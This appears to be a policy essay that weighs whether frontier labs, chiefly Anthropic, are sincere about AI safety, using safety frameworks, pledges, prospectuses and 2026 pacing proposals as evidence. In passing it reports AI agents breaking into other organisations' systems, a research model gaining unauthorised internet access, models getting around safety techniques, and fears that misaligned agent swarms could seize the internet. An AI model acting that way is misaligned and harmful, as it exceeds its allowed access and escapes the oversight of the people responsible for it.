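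Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. That February, Meta published a framework and xAI published a draft. On 29 September 2025, California's governor signed SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it.

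Within two years, one company's voluntary policy had become a legal duty in the state where most of the leading American labs are based. The policy did not spread to every lab. Mistral and Zhipu made the promise in Seoul, but by June 2026 the institute had found no published framework from either.

The order of events fits Anthropic's claim that its rivals followed its example, but it gives less support to the claim that a careful lab must be ahead. The clearest case in which rivals may have copied Anthropic dates from September 2023, when most people in the industry considered OpenAI's GPT-4 the best model available.

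### Other reasons for the spread

Governments were asking for these policies too. Before its AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. On 27 October it published guidance on what they should contain, listing "responsible capability scaling" first. OpenAI had announced its plans the day before, and may have been responding to Anthropic, to the British government, or to both. Google DeepMind published just before the Seoul summit, so its motive is similarly unclear. Meta and xAI published when the Paris deadline arrived.

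Anthropic could still have had influence. The British phrase resembles the name of Anthropic's RSP, and officials could point to that policy as proof that a company could adopt one. In that case, Anthropic influenced its rivals through governments rather than through the competition for recruits that Amodei emphasizes.

The labs also drew on the same people, so they could have arrived at similar policies without copying each other. METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, had tested models from both OpenAI and Anthropic that year. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and researchers have continued to move between the two.

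Government pressure can easily be mistaken for copying, as two events from 2026 show. In April Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of trusted organizations, and in June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so at the request of the US government. Fortune (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the Commerce Department evaluate their most powerful models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done earlier. The government was seeking these agreements as well.

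### Copying downwards

The frameworks have also weakened in similar ways. Reviewers for the Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) said the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. SB 53 only partly fills the gap, because companies write their own frameworks and can weaken them if they publish and explain the change.

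On 15 April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Ten months later, in February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause alone with conditions that depend on its competitors. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". It may have made later retreats easier, but it can't have started the trend, because OpenAI's revision came first.

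Anthropic adopted a similar clause before OpenAI did. In a footnote to the October 2024 version of the RSP, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. It promised that if it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. If OpenAI copied its clause, Anthropic is the most likely source.

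But similar clauses are no better evidence of copying than similar frameworks are. All the labs faced the same competition, the same difficulty in measuring dangerous abilities and, from January 2025, a US administration that disliked AI regulation. Anthropic's defenders can't consistently credit its example for the spread of frameworks and blame the market for their weakening, nor can its critics do the reverse.

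Such clauses can lower standards even if nobody copied them. Suppose three labs each promise strong safeguards unless a rival releases a dangerous model without them. One careless release by a fourth lab would then free all three from their promises. Each could truthfully say that it added little to the risk, as in Glover's story of the bandits and the beans. The Future of Life Institute quotes Russell as saying that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is "demonstrably unsafe". His description is harsher than the wording of the policies, though Anthropic's does allow the company to go ahead in a high-risk situation partly because of its rivals.

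The frameworks that remain also leave companies a lot of discretion. Reviewers found that the frameworks rarely set numerical thresholds, that OpenAI's leaders can override its safety advisory group, and that nobody outside Google DeepMind can tell which internal body could halt a release without the executives' consent. They judged xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding". A rival that copies a framework without its constraints does little to reduce its own risk, so five published frameworks are weak evidence that d is large.

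### What a good test of influence would need

To show that one lab influenced another, researchers would need a practice with a clear first adopter and a known date, and rivals that had no other strong reason to adopt it, such as a government request, a scandal, or advice from the same advisers. Researchers should also choose the practices before checking whether rivals copied them, because a lab that lists its own successes will tend to leave out the practices that nobody copied. Internal records from a rival would help most, since they could show whether its managers changed their practices because they were losing recruits.

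Publishing system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model before each conversation, comes close to meeting these conditions. Anthropic began publishing Claude's in August 2024. This takes little effort, and no major law required it. Almost two years later, the institute found that only xAI, of the other eight companies, had published any system prompts. xAI was also under other pressure, because it started in May 2025 after Grok had repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Anthropic's example seems to have had almost no effect on this practice, perhaps because recruits don't care much about system prompts.

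Anthropic can also copy its rivals. In summer 2025 OpenAI was the only company in the Index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and by June 2026 Anthropic had published one too. SB 53 may have contributed, because it requires large developers to give employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

The review of cybersecurity tests is a clearer case. Anthropic wrote that it began the review in response to OpenAI's disclosure and urged other labs to do the same. Meta disclosed its incident six days after Anthropic's report, though it had probably heard from Irregular by then. Google had both companies' examples and apparently Irregular's notice, but said nothing publicly until a newspaper reported the story.

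## What costly choices and broken pledges show about motive

Comparing the labs' safety records does not show why any of them acted as it did. A lab might publish an embarrassing failure out of conscience or because it expects candor to attract customers. Outsiders cannot observe motives directly, but they can ask how likely a choice would be under each motive, and economists have worked out which choices best distinguish one motive from another.

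### Why words are weak evidence

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how little an insider can convey through cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice and that nobody can check. Suppose a lab knows how careful it is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public considers every value equally likely. The public wants its trust in the lab, measured on the same scale, to match how careful the lab is, but the lab wants 0.1 more. The public can't take exact figures at face value, because a lab at 0.5 would then claim 0.6.

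In Crawford and Sobel's model, this lab can convey at most whether its carefulness is above or below 0.3. The public responds to a "low" message with trust of 0.15 and to a "high" one with trust of 0.65, the midpoints of the two ranges. A lab at 0.3 wants trust of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so labs below 0.3 prefer to send the low message and labs above it prefer the high one. If the lab wanted 0.25 more trust than it deserved, the public would learn nothing from its words.

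Extra trust brings a frontier lab customers, recruits and friendly legislators. So when a lab says it is concerned about AI's dangers and nobody can check the claim, the statement is weak evidence of its motives, even if it is true. A published test that makes the lab's own model look bad is better evidence, because outsiders can often repeat it.

Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how actions can convey information that words can't. In Spence's example, able workers produce 2 and less able workers produce 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Workers can get an education, which teaches them nothing useful but takes able workers half as much effort. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Measured in the same units as pay, the effort of getting that education is 0.75 for an able worker and 1.5 for a less able one. Since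 the raise is only 1, only able workers study, and employers can rely on the diploma to identify them.

A costly action is a credible signal of a lab's motives only if it is more expensive for a lab that is faking. A lab that holds back a model loses the same sales whatever its motives. But a lab that fears a catastrophe gets something it values in return, while one that cares only about profit gets nothing unless its restraint also pleases customers, staff or regulators. The credibility of a sacrifice therefore depends partly on how much of the lost money the lab could expect to earn back.

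### Putting numbers on an action

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an action points to one motive over another:

P(act if sincere) / P(act if cover)

The top figure is the probability that a lab would act this way if its concern guided its conduct, and the bottom figure is the probability if its warnings were moral cover. A ratio above 1 is evidence of sincerity, and one below 1 is evidence of cover. Multiplying the prior odds of sincerity by the ratio gives the new odds.

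A reader might start with even odds that a lab is sincere. The lab then delays the release of a dangerous model, which the reader thinks a sincere lab would do with probability 0.6 and a cynical one with probability 0.2. The delay is three times as likely from a sincere lab, so the odds become 3:1 in favor of sincerity. Then the lab drops a safety pledge, which the reader thinks a sincere lab would do with probability 0.4 and a cynical one with probability 0.8. This is half as likely from a sincere lab, so the odds fall to 3:2, or a 60% chance that the lab is sincere.

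These probabilities are invented, and a critic could choose others. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the actions are separate pieces of evidence. If a lab drops a pledge and orders more chips because of the same competitive pressure, a reader who gives both actions full weight counts that pressure twice.

A lab could also be sincere but biased by its wish to lead, and that possibility leads to different predictions.

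| Kind of sacrifice | Moral cover | Honest strategy | Sincere but biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins back its cost in sales, recruits or goodwill | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| Loses revenue with little return | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |
| Gives up part of the lead | Unlikely | Likely if the safety gain is large | Unlikely |

An honest lab that believes its lead protects the world will also be reluctant to give it up, so the difference in the bottom row is one of degree. In the example, a biased lab would be as likely as an honest one to delay a release (0.6), but as likely as a cynical one to drop a pledge that threatened its lead (0.8). If the three explanations start out equally likely, the two actions together put bias at 55%, honest strategy at 27% and cover at 18%. The most useful evidence is therefore what a lab does when safety would require giving up its lead, because willingness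 to lose revenue doesn't distinguish an honest lab from a biased one.

### Two lists of nine

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, and Dario Amodei each listed choices Anthropic had made over roughly the past year. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Calvin wrote on 19 October, after Anthropic had tried to calm the anger over its leaked draft of a federal AI bill, and that Amodei replied on X two days later.

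Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's nine complaints about Anthropic. Four were about speed. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips, made deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on computing to speed up its research. Two were about its own rules. It had abandoned its promise to pause alone and written a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that, according to Calvin, puts no binding limits on how it uses models internally. The last three were about Washington. Anthropic had sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, blaming Claude's break-ins on a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. It had also circulated the draft bill and commented that nobody can do safety from second place.

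Amodei answered with nine choices that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. The company had delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models, put strict biological safeguards on Claude, refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, and clashed with the US Defense Department. It had supported California's SB 53 and export controls. He also cited his essay on AI policy, the company's long safety reports, and its gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thought these far outweighed Calvin's list. He said the four complaints about speed described ordinary business that predated his September call for a slowdown, and he defended the changes to Anthropic's rules as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that the company could have handled the matters behind the three complaints about Washington better, and he took responsibility for them.

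The totals are uninformative because each man chose which items to count. Amodei himself pointed out that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every one of his. Mowshowitz thinks that the costs were real and that none of the nine was a "nefarious scheme", but that other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases. An action that a lab could hardly have avoided is weak evidence about its motives, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

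### Sacrifices that cost revenue

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and released them generally in June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei wrote that the delay probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so four months was a large part of whatever advantage Anthropic had over Chinese developers.

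A cynical company would have had some reasons to wait too. An attack on a hospital using Mythos would have been terrible for business, and the restricted release advertised how powerful the model was. Anthropic may also have been short of chips. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company admitted underestimating its computing needs. Even so, four months is a long time to keep the best product off the general market, and a likelihood ratio of 2 or 3 against cover seems fair. The delay is much weaker evidence against bias, because a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. The delay therefore reduced Anthropic's sales and standing without necessarily slowing its research.

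The strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards is further, though weaker, evidence of sincerity. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the safeguards are and that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Even a cynical lab would have some safeguards, since a biological attack planned with its model could ruin the company. But it would have little reason to be so much stricter than its competitors that it lost customers.

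Anthropic also loses revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, but some of those firms are potential competitors, and the refusal is popular with American politicians who worry about China. Supporting export controls has similar side benefits. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting them, which suggests that commercial interests alone don't require a leading lab to do so. Anthropic's two choices are mild evidence that its safety argument isn't a cover for commercial motives, but they can't show whether it would give up its lead, because both help to protect it.

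The dispute with the Defense Department is the best example on Amodei's list. Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the consequences. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August, a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September, a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

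Judging Anthropic's motive requires knowing how much it expected to lose by refusing, which may have been less than it did lose. It may also have expected to win admirers. But a company that wanted to look principled at little risk would not confront its own government, and Anthropic has kept fighting since the losses became clear. This is good evidence that some of its principles constrain its business. It is less relevant to the claim that safety-minded labs must lead, because the principles it defended concerned how a government uses AI, and the company could defend them without slowing its work on new models.

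As of October, Amodei's nine choices had cost Anthropic money, caused it political trouble and delayed releases, but none had delayed the training of a model. Anthropic did postpone a training run later that autumn, after rivals had begun to endorse a slowdown. The nine choices are hard to explain if the lab's warnings are only a pretext, but a biased lab would be about as likely to make them as an honest one.

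### Choices that protected the lead

A lab needs enormous computing power to stay at the frontier, so it would probably make big purchases whatever its motive. The terms are more informative. By the time of its share offering, Anthropic had $750 billion in computing commitments. Mills reports that some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, and that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere and jeopardize the company's access to computing. A lab that thought it might have to stop training for a year would want contracts it could still afford if it did. Anthropic could keep selling Claude during a pause, so these contracts don't rule one out, but they make a long one more expensive, which counts somewhat against the honest strategy.

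Anthropic's spending on automating AI research counts more heavily. The company has warned of the dangers of such work since 2023, so Amodei's reply that this work predated September does not fully answer Calvin. Calling the work ordinary business doesn't help much either, since the question is whether the warnings make Anthropic's business any different. An honest lab could say that automated researchers also work on safety, and that rivals will automate their research anyway. A biased lab would find the second reason especially persuasive, and a cynical lab would do the same work for profit alone.

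Nate Soares, writing as So8res, argues that anyone who takes on the job of building superintelligence has an even greater responsibility to "change the circumstances" that supposedly make it necessary. Legislation is the most direct way for Anthropic to do that. In June 2026 Amodei publicly asked for compulsory testing and government power to block dangerous models. The draft bill shows what his company was offering Congress in private, so it is better evidence of what the company wanted than a public essay.

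Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. The bill would also override some state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a defense of the draft by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses that power. He said the threshold for catastrophic risk came from existing California law. He also said the bill would override state laws because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass anything that doesn't limit regulation, and he promised to revise the draft to make clear that states could still regulate things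 like a lab's capacity to shut down a model.

Mowshowitz replies that a court hearing suits ordinary workplace and chemical hazards, but some AI disasters would be irreversible, so the government must be able to block a model first and argue about it afterwards. He adds that the lab would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. To him this "looks like choosing to prioritize their business interests". He also notes that the government has already intervened this way against Fable 5, an Anthropic model, without any formal procedure. That experience gives Anthropic an honest reason, as well as a commercial one, to want a judge involved.

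Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's bill stronger in some ways than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, and weaker in others, though not clearly better than passing nothing. But a negotiator who wants a strict law would normally open with more than he expects to get, and Anthropic opened with a compromise. It also compromised on the power to stop a release, which threatens a leading lab far more than a duty to disclose does. Amodei says that Anthropic argued for a stronger version of SB 53, a disclosure law, than California passed. Together, the two bills suggest that Anthropic welcomes rules until they might threaten its lead. A cynical lab and a biased one would both prefer a weaker blocking power, so the draft is evidence against the honest strategy but does little to show whether cover or bias explains it. The revised text will be better evidence, because Anthropic now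 knows that safety advocates will read it.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the central promise of Anthropic's original 2023 safety policy, which was to "commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever the company could not meet its safety requirements for them. At first, the only exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 footnote about rivals without equivalent safeguards widened that exception, but Anthropic did not change how it presented the policy. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still began with "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

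Anthropic removed that language on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a strong argument that even a state could not use or steal the system to cause a catastrophe, and that the system is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical development work, examine Claude systematically for signs of misalignment, and publish the results. It writes that it cannot alone guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

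GovAI explains that under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Now it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic also raised the threshold at which it treats automated research as a concern. Previously, it would have had to show how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level if a model could do all the work of one of its entry-level remote researchers.

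Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and added new duties. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why the benefits justify those risks. It must also set public safety goals and grade its own progress. An outside expert must review the risk report if it covers an extremely capable model and omits important information.

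Anthropic gave two reasons besides its argument against pausing alone and the ambiguity of its tests. The first was that the US government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and safety had gained little support there. The second was that one company might be unable to implement some of the planned safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting models against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the future safeguards loosely, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time*, as quoted by Futurism, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

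Critics disagreed about whether the decision was wrong, but many agreed that Anthropic had broken a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he also thinks the company should never have published the policy and should answer for breaking its word. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Ulysses tied to the mast. When someone complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not reading them. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy stated the conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them.

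Mowshowitz thinks it was better for Anthropic to admit the change in advance than to break the promise silently later. His main objection is that under the new policy Anthropic may be the first to cross a dangerous threshold, which would add far more to the risk than following a less careful rival across it, as the 2024 exception allowed. Anthropic's promise to delay if it has a clear lead partly answers this, but doesn't cover a close race, which is the most likely kind.

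GovAI's writers initially reacted negatively to the change but came round to it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pledge and pause, which would mean falling behind; keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding; or drop the pledge and explain why, which they preferred. They had never thought a pause likely. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute took the harshest view, saying the announcement was strategic and meant to show that Anthropic was "open for business".

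The change is not strong evidence that Anthropic's safety argument is a cover. An honest lab that came to think a lone pause useless would also have dropped the promise, and a cynical one could have escaped it more quietly by writing easy requirements for the next level or relying on the exception when the time came. The change is better evidence of bias, because Anthropic kept the safeguards that inconvenience customers but dropped the promise that could have made it lose the lead. It was plainly willing to lose money, since that same month it was holding Mythos back from general release and refusing the Defense Department's terms.

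This was also the second time such a reassurance had failed. Ruben Bloom, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier. When Anthropic pushed it anyway, they offered the safety policy as the reason not to worry. The company may never have formally promised to stay behind the frontier, but Mowshowitz says it knew people were making major life decisions on that understanding and did not correct them. If an honest lab revised its plans only because it had learned something, some revisions would probably reduce its lead and others would protect it. Both of these revisions protected Anthropic's lead, though two is a small sample.

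Spence's argument explains why the original promise deserved less trust than it got. Anthropic could revise the policy at any time, so in 2023 the promise was as easy for a cynical lab to make as for a sincere one. Anthropic got the benefits immediately. Habryka says the promise gave employees "social license" to work there, and many of them are now extremely rich. The only penalty for breaking it was embarrassment, which turned out to be bearable, since investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion nine months later. Anthropic's next promise about the future is therefore weaker evidence than its first one was. Mowshowitz puts more hope in labs taking a stand now, as Anthropic did against the Defense Department, than in promises to take one later.

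### What Anthropic told investors

Investors can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus. An article in The State of AI argues that this sets Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October 2026, apart from its earlier warnings, which carried little risk for the company and helped its brand.

In the prospectus, Anthropic repeated its warning of existential risk and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. According to Nolan, it also admitted that Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could corrupt the training of its successors. The company added that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may make their alignment harder for Anthropic to measure, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

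If Anthropic had frightened the public and reassured its investors, that would have been strong evidence that its warnings were a cover for other motives. It gave both the same warning, which rules out the crudest version of the charge. But a long list of dangers is also an easy way to protect against lawsuits, and Anthropic's lawyers had little choice but to include one after its own staff had publicly put the chance of human extinction above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had already raised the question in September of how the lawyers would word it. A cynical lab in the same position would have written much the same thing, so we can infer almost nothing about Anthropic's motive from the warning to investors.

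Mills reports that Anthropic expects its success to depend largely on developing the best frontier models, and that it concedes their capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the company's models for as long as necessary. He can keep that promise only by giving up the advantage that the prospectus describes as essential to the business. Investors have been warned of this conflict but not told how he would resolve it.

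In the *Fortune* article *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote so much about what could go wrong for shareholders and so little about what could go wrong for everyone else. He wants AI companies to write a second prospectus for the public. His complaint is really about securities law, since Anthropic was writing the document the law requires. A company that volunteered a public prospectus would give better evidence of its motives than a required filing does. Anthropic's regular risk reports partly serve this purpose, though its executives decide what to leave out.

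### OpenAI's promise of openness

When OpenAI's founders announced the company in December 2015, they promised to encourage their researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world. Futurism gives the usual account, that the promise was sincere but money corrupted it when OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft and closed its technology.

The emails released through Musk's lawsuit make this hard to believe. In January 2016, less than a month after the announcement, Ilya Sutskever wrote to his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought it would then be "totally OK to not share the science", but that sharing everything was right for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied, "Yup." This exchange took place years before Microsoft invested in 2019.

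The benefits of openness thus made up for the sacrifice, since it helped OpenAI hire while the company had little that rivals wanted to copy. The founders expected to drop it once it became a disadvantage, and a cynical lab would have done the same. But Sutskever also argued, on safety grounds, that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous developer with enough hardware build the unsafe kind. An honest lab could have reached that conclusion, and closing the technology would then have been the responsible choice. The decision to close it was therefore about as likely from an honest lab as from a cynical one, which means a likelihood ratio close to 1.

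The delay in telling anyone is more damaging. OpenAI first said publicly that it expected to publish less in its 2018 Charter, more than two years after Sutskever's email. In the meantime it was recruiting people who may have joined because of the promise, and an honest lab would have had good reason to tell them. In 2023, OpenAI declined to explain how it had built GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

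Anthropic does somewhat better on the same test. It published the exceptions to its promise, though only in a footnote, and it announced that it was ending the promise before it had to choose between pausing and breaking it. But its employees had told outsiders that the promise was binding, and there is no sign that the company corrected them.

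## How a warning lab responds when its rivals become more careful

If a lab must lead because its rivals are reckless, it should need the lead less as those rivals become more careful. It should welcome the change, ask for proof, and trade some of its lead for restraint it can verify. Outsiders can check now whether it does, without relying on its promises about the future. Anthropic had several chances to respond this way in autumn 2026.

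A warning lab's need to lead should shrink quickly as its rivals become more careful, according to the formula for total risk. In the earlier example, a lab with a 10% risk raised its chance of leading from 10% to 40%, while its rivals carried an 18% risk. That lowered total risk by 2.4 percentage points before counting lost time. If the rivals cut their own risk to 12%, the same push would lower the total by only 0.6 points. The push would then be worthwhile only if the lost time raised everyone's risk by less than about 5%, compared with 16% before.

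The table gives the likeliest reaction under each explanation of a lab's motives.

| What happens | Honest lab | Cynical lab | Biased lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival backs its safety plan | Asks for terms it can check | Enjoys the credit and puts off the terms | Doubts the rival means it |
| A rival pauses training | Considers slowing too | Uses the time to gain ground | Sees proof of the rival's carelessness |
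| The government offers a weak agreement | Signs and asks for more | Signs and asks for nothing | Signs but insists it must still lead |
| A rival reveals valuable data | Reveals its own and helps improve the measure | Studies the data and reveals little | Finds fault with the measure |
| It could slow down alone | Does so if the safety gain is large | Does so if it is cheap or popular | Delays products before research |

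These are tendencies, and a lab may have good reasons to depart from them. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Anthropic had sought to make AI companies compete on safety. If OpenAI became more careful, that would therefore be a success for Anthropic's strategy, but it could also weaken Anthropic's selling point.

### The call for pacing

OpenAI slowed down first, though it had little choice. On 18 August, four weeks after disclosing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. A lab with any of the three motives might have paused after such an incident.

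In his September essay, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the break-in as one company's failure. He thought every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them, and he mentioned Anthropic's own incidents. A biased lab would have cited the break-in as proof that OpenAI could not be trusted. Amodei also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

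*Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) dates the essay to Saturday, 12 September. Amodei proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators.

Within days, Altman, Musk and other industry leaders said that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too, and that it didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would require government support, so on this point Altman sounded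 more ready to start. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that Altman also backed independent auditors and shared standards, and warned against concentrating AI power among a few entities.

This is better evidence of a race to the top than the spread of safety frameworks is, because Anthropic made a specific offer on a known date and a rival publicly credited the idea. But Altman had only promised to copy it, so Anthropic had good reason to welcome the promise and wait to see what access OpenAI's evaluators would get.

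The plan is weaker evidence of Anthropic's motives. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". An honest strategist would design it that way because companies are unlikely to sign an agreement that ruins them, but a self-interested company near the front would also favor that design because it could slow down and keep its place.

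### The White House Accord and "second place"

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It was repairing its own containment, so the pause didn't oblige anyone else to stop. Still, a company that cared only about winning would have been reluctant to give up eleven days of frontier training.

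During that pause, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Signing was so easy that honest, cynical and biased labs would all have done it. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", which is what an honest lab would say, while Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

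News from the same day gave Anthropic reasons both to trust and to distrust OpenAI, and could support whichever view someone already held. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", although it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Basu also cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models broke into other organizations' systems.

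The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" came after the accord. Nathan Calvin attributes it to Anthropic in the list that Mowshowitz reproduces, but he doesn't name the speaker or the occasion. Without those details, a comment made after a White House event about American dominance could refer to the country's place rather than the company's.

If the remark meant that Anthropic itself must be ahead to do safety work, then no improvement at OpenAI could reduce Anthropic's need to lead, and the leadership claim can't be tested by seeing how Anthropic responds to more careful rivals. That reading also implies that only one lab can do safety work at any time. Anthropic's history contradicts this, since it did safety research on the first Claude without trying to be first to market. A narrower reading, that a lab with outdated models has little influence, is much easier to defend.

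A biased lab might say such a thing because it believed it, and a cynical one might say it to please the White House. An honest lab might say it carelessly, but should then correct it. Amodei later admitted that the race to the top doesn't require a lead, which looks like a correction, although he still prefers to lead. Mowshowitz goes further, arguing that a lab that can race to the top from second or joint first place doesn't need to race to superintelligence as well.

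### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The article warned that it would be difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure the developers might agree on.

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then test it on text it hasn't seen. For each token in that text, they calculate the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The average is the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, and a lower figure means better predictions. A model that gave every correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of about 0.69.

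Labs guard these figures closely because they show how fast a company is improving. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. He proposed that developers agree on common limits for loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for the software that reads models' written reasoning. He expected further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

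The figures also showed that OpenAI's progress had been speeding up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, found that the loss of OpenAI's models had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. So Anthropic learned that its rival was unusually open and was also improving its models quickly. A company raising money might not mind investors seeing that curve, but it could have shown them the curve in a private presentation, without Anthropic and Google seeing it too.

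The measure could also favor OpenAI. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,050. If the first splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and the second into 1,500, their average losses are 0.84 and 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would stop only the second lab, though its model is no better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would remove this source of unfairness.

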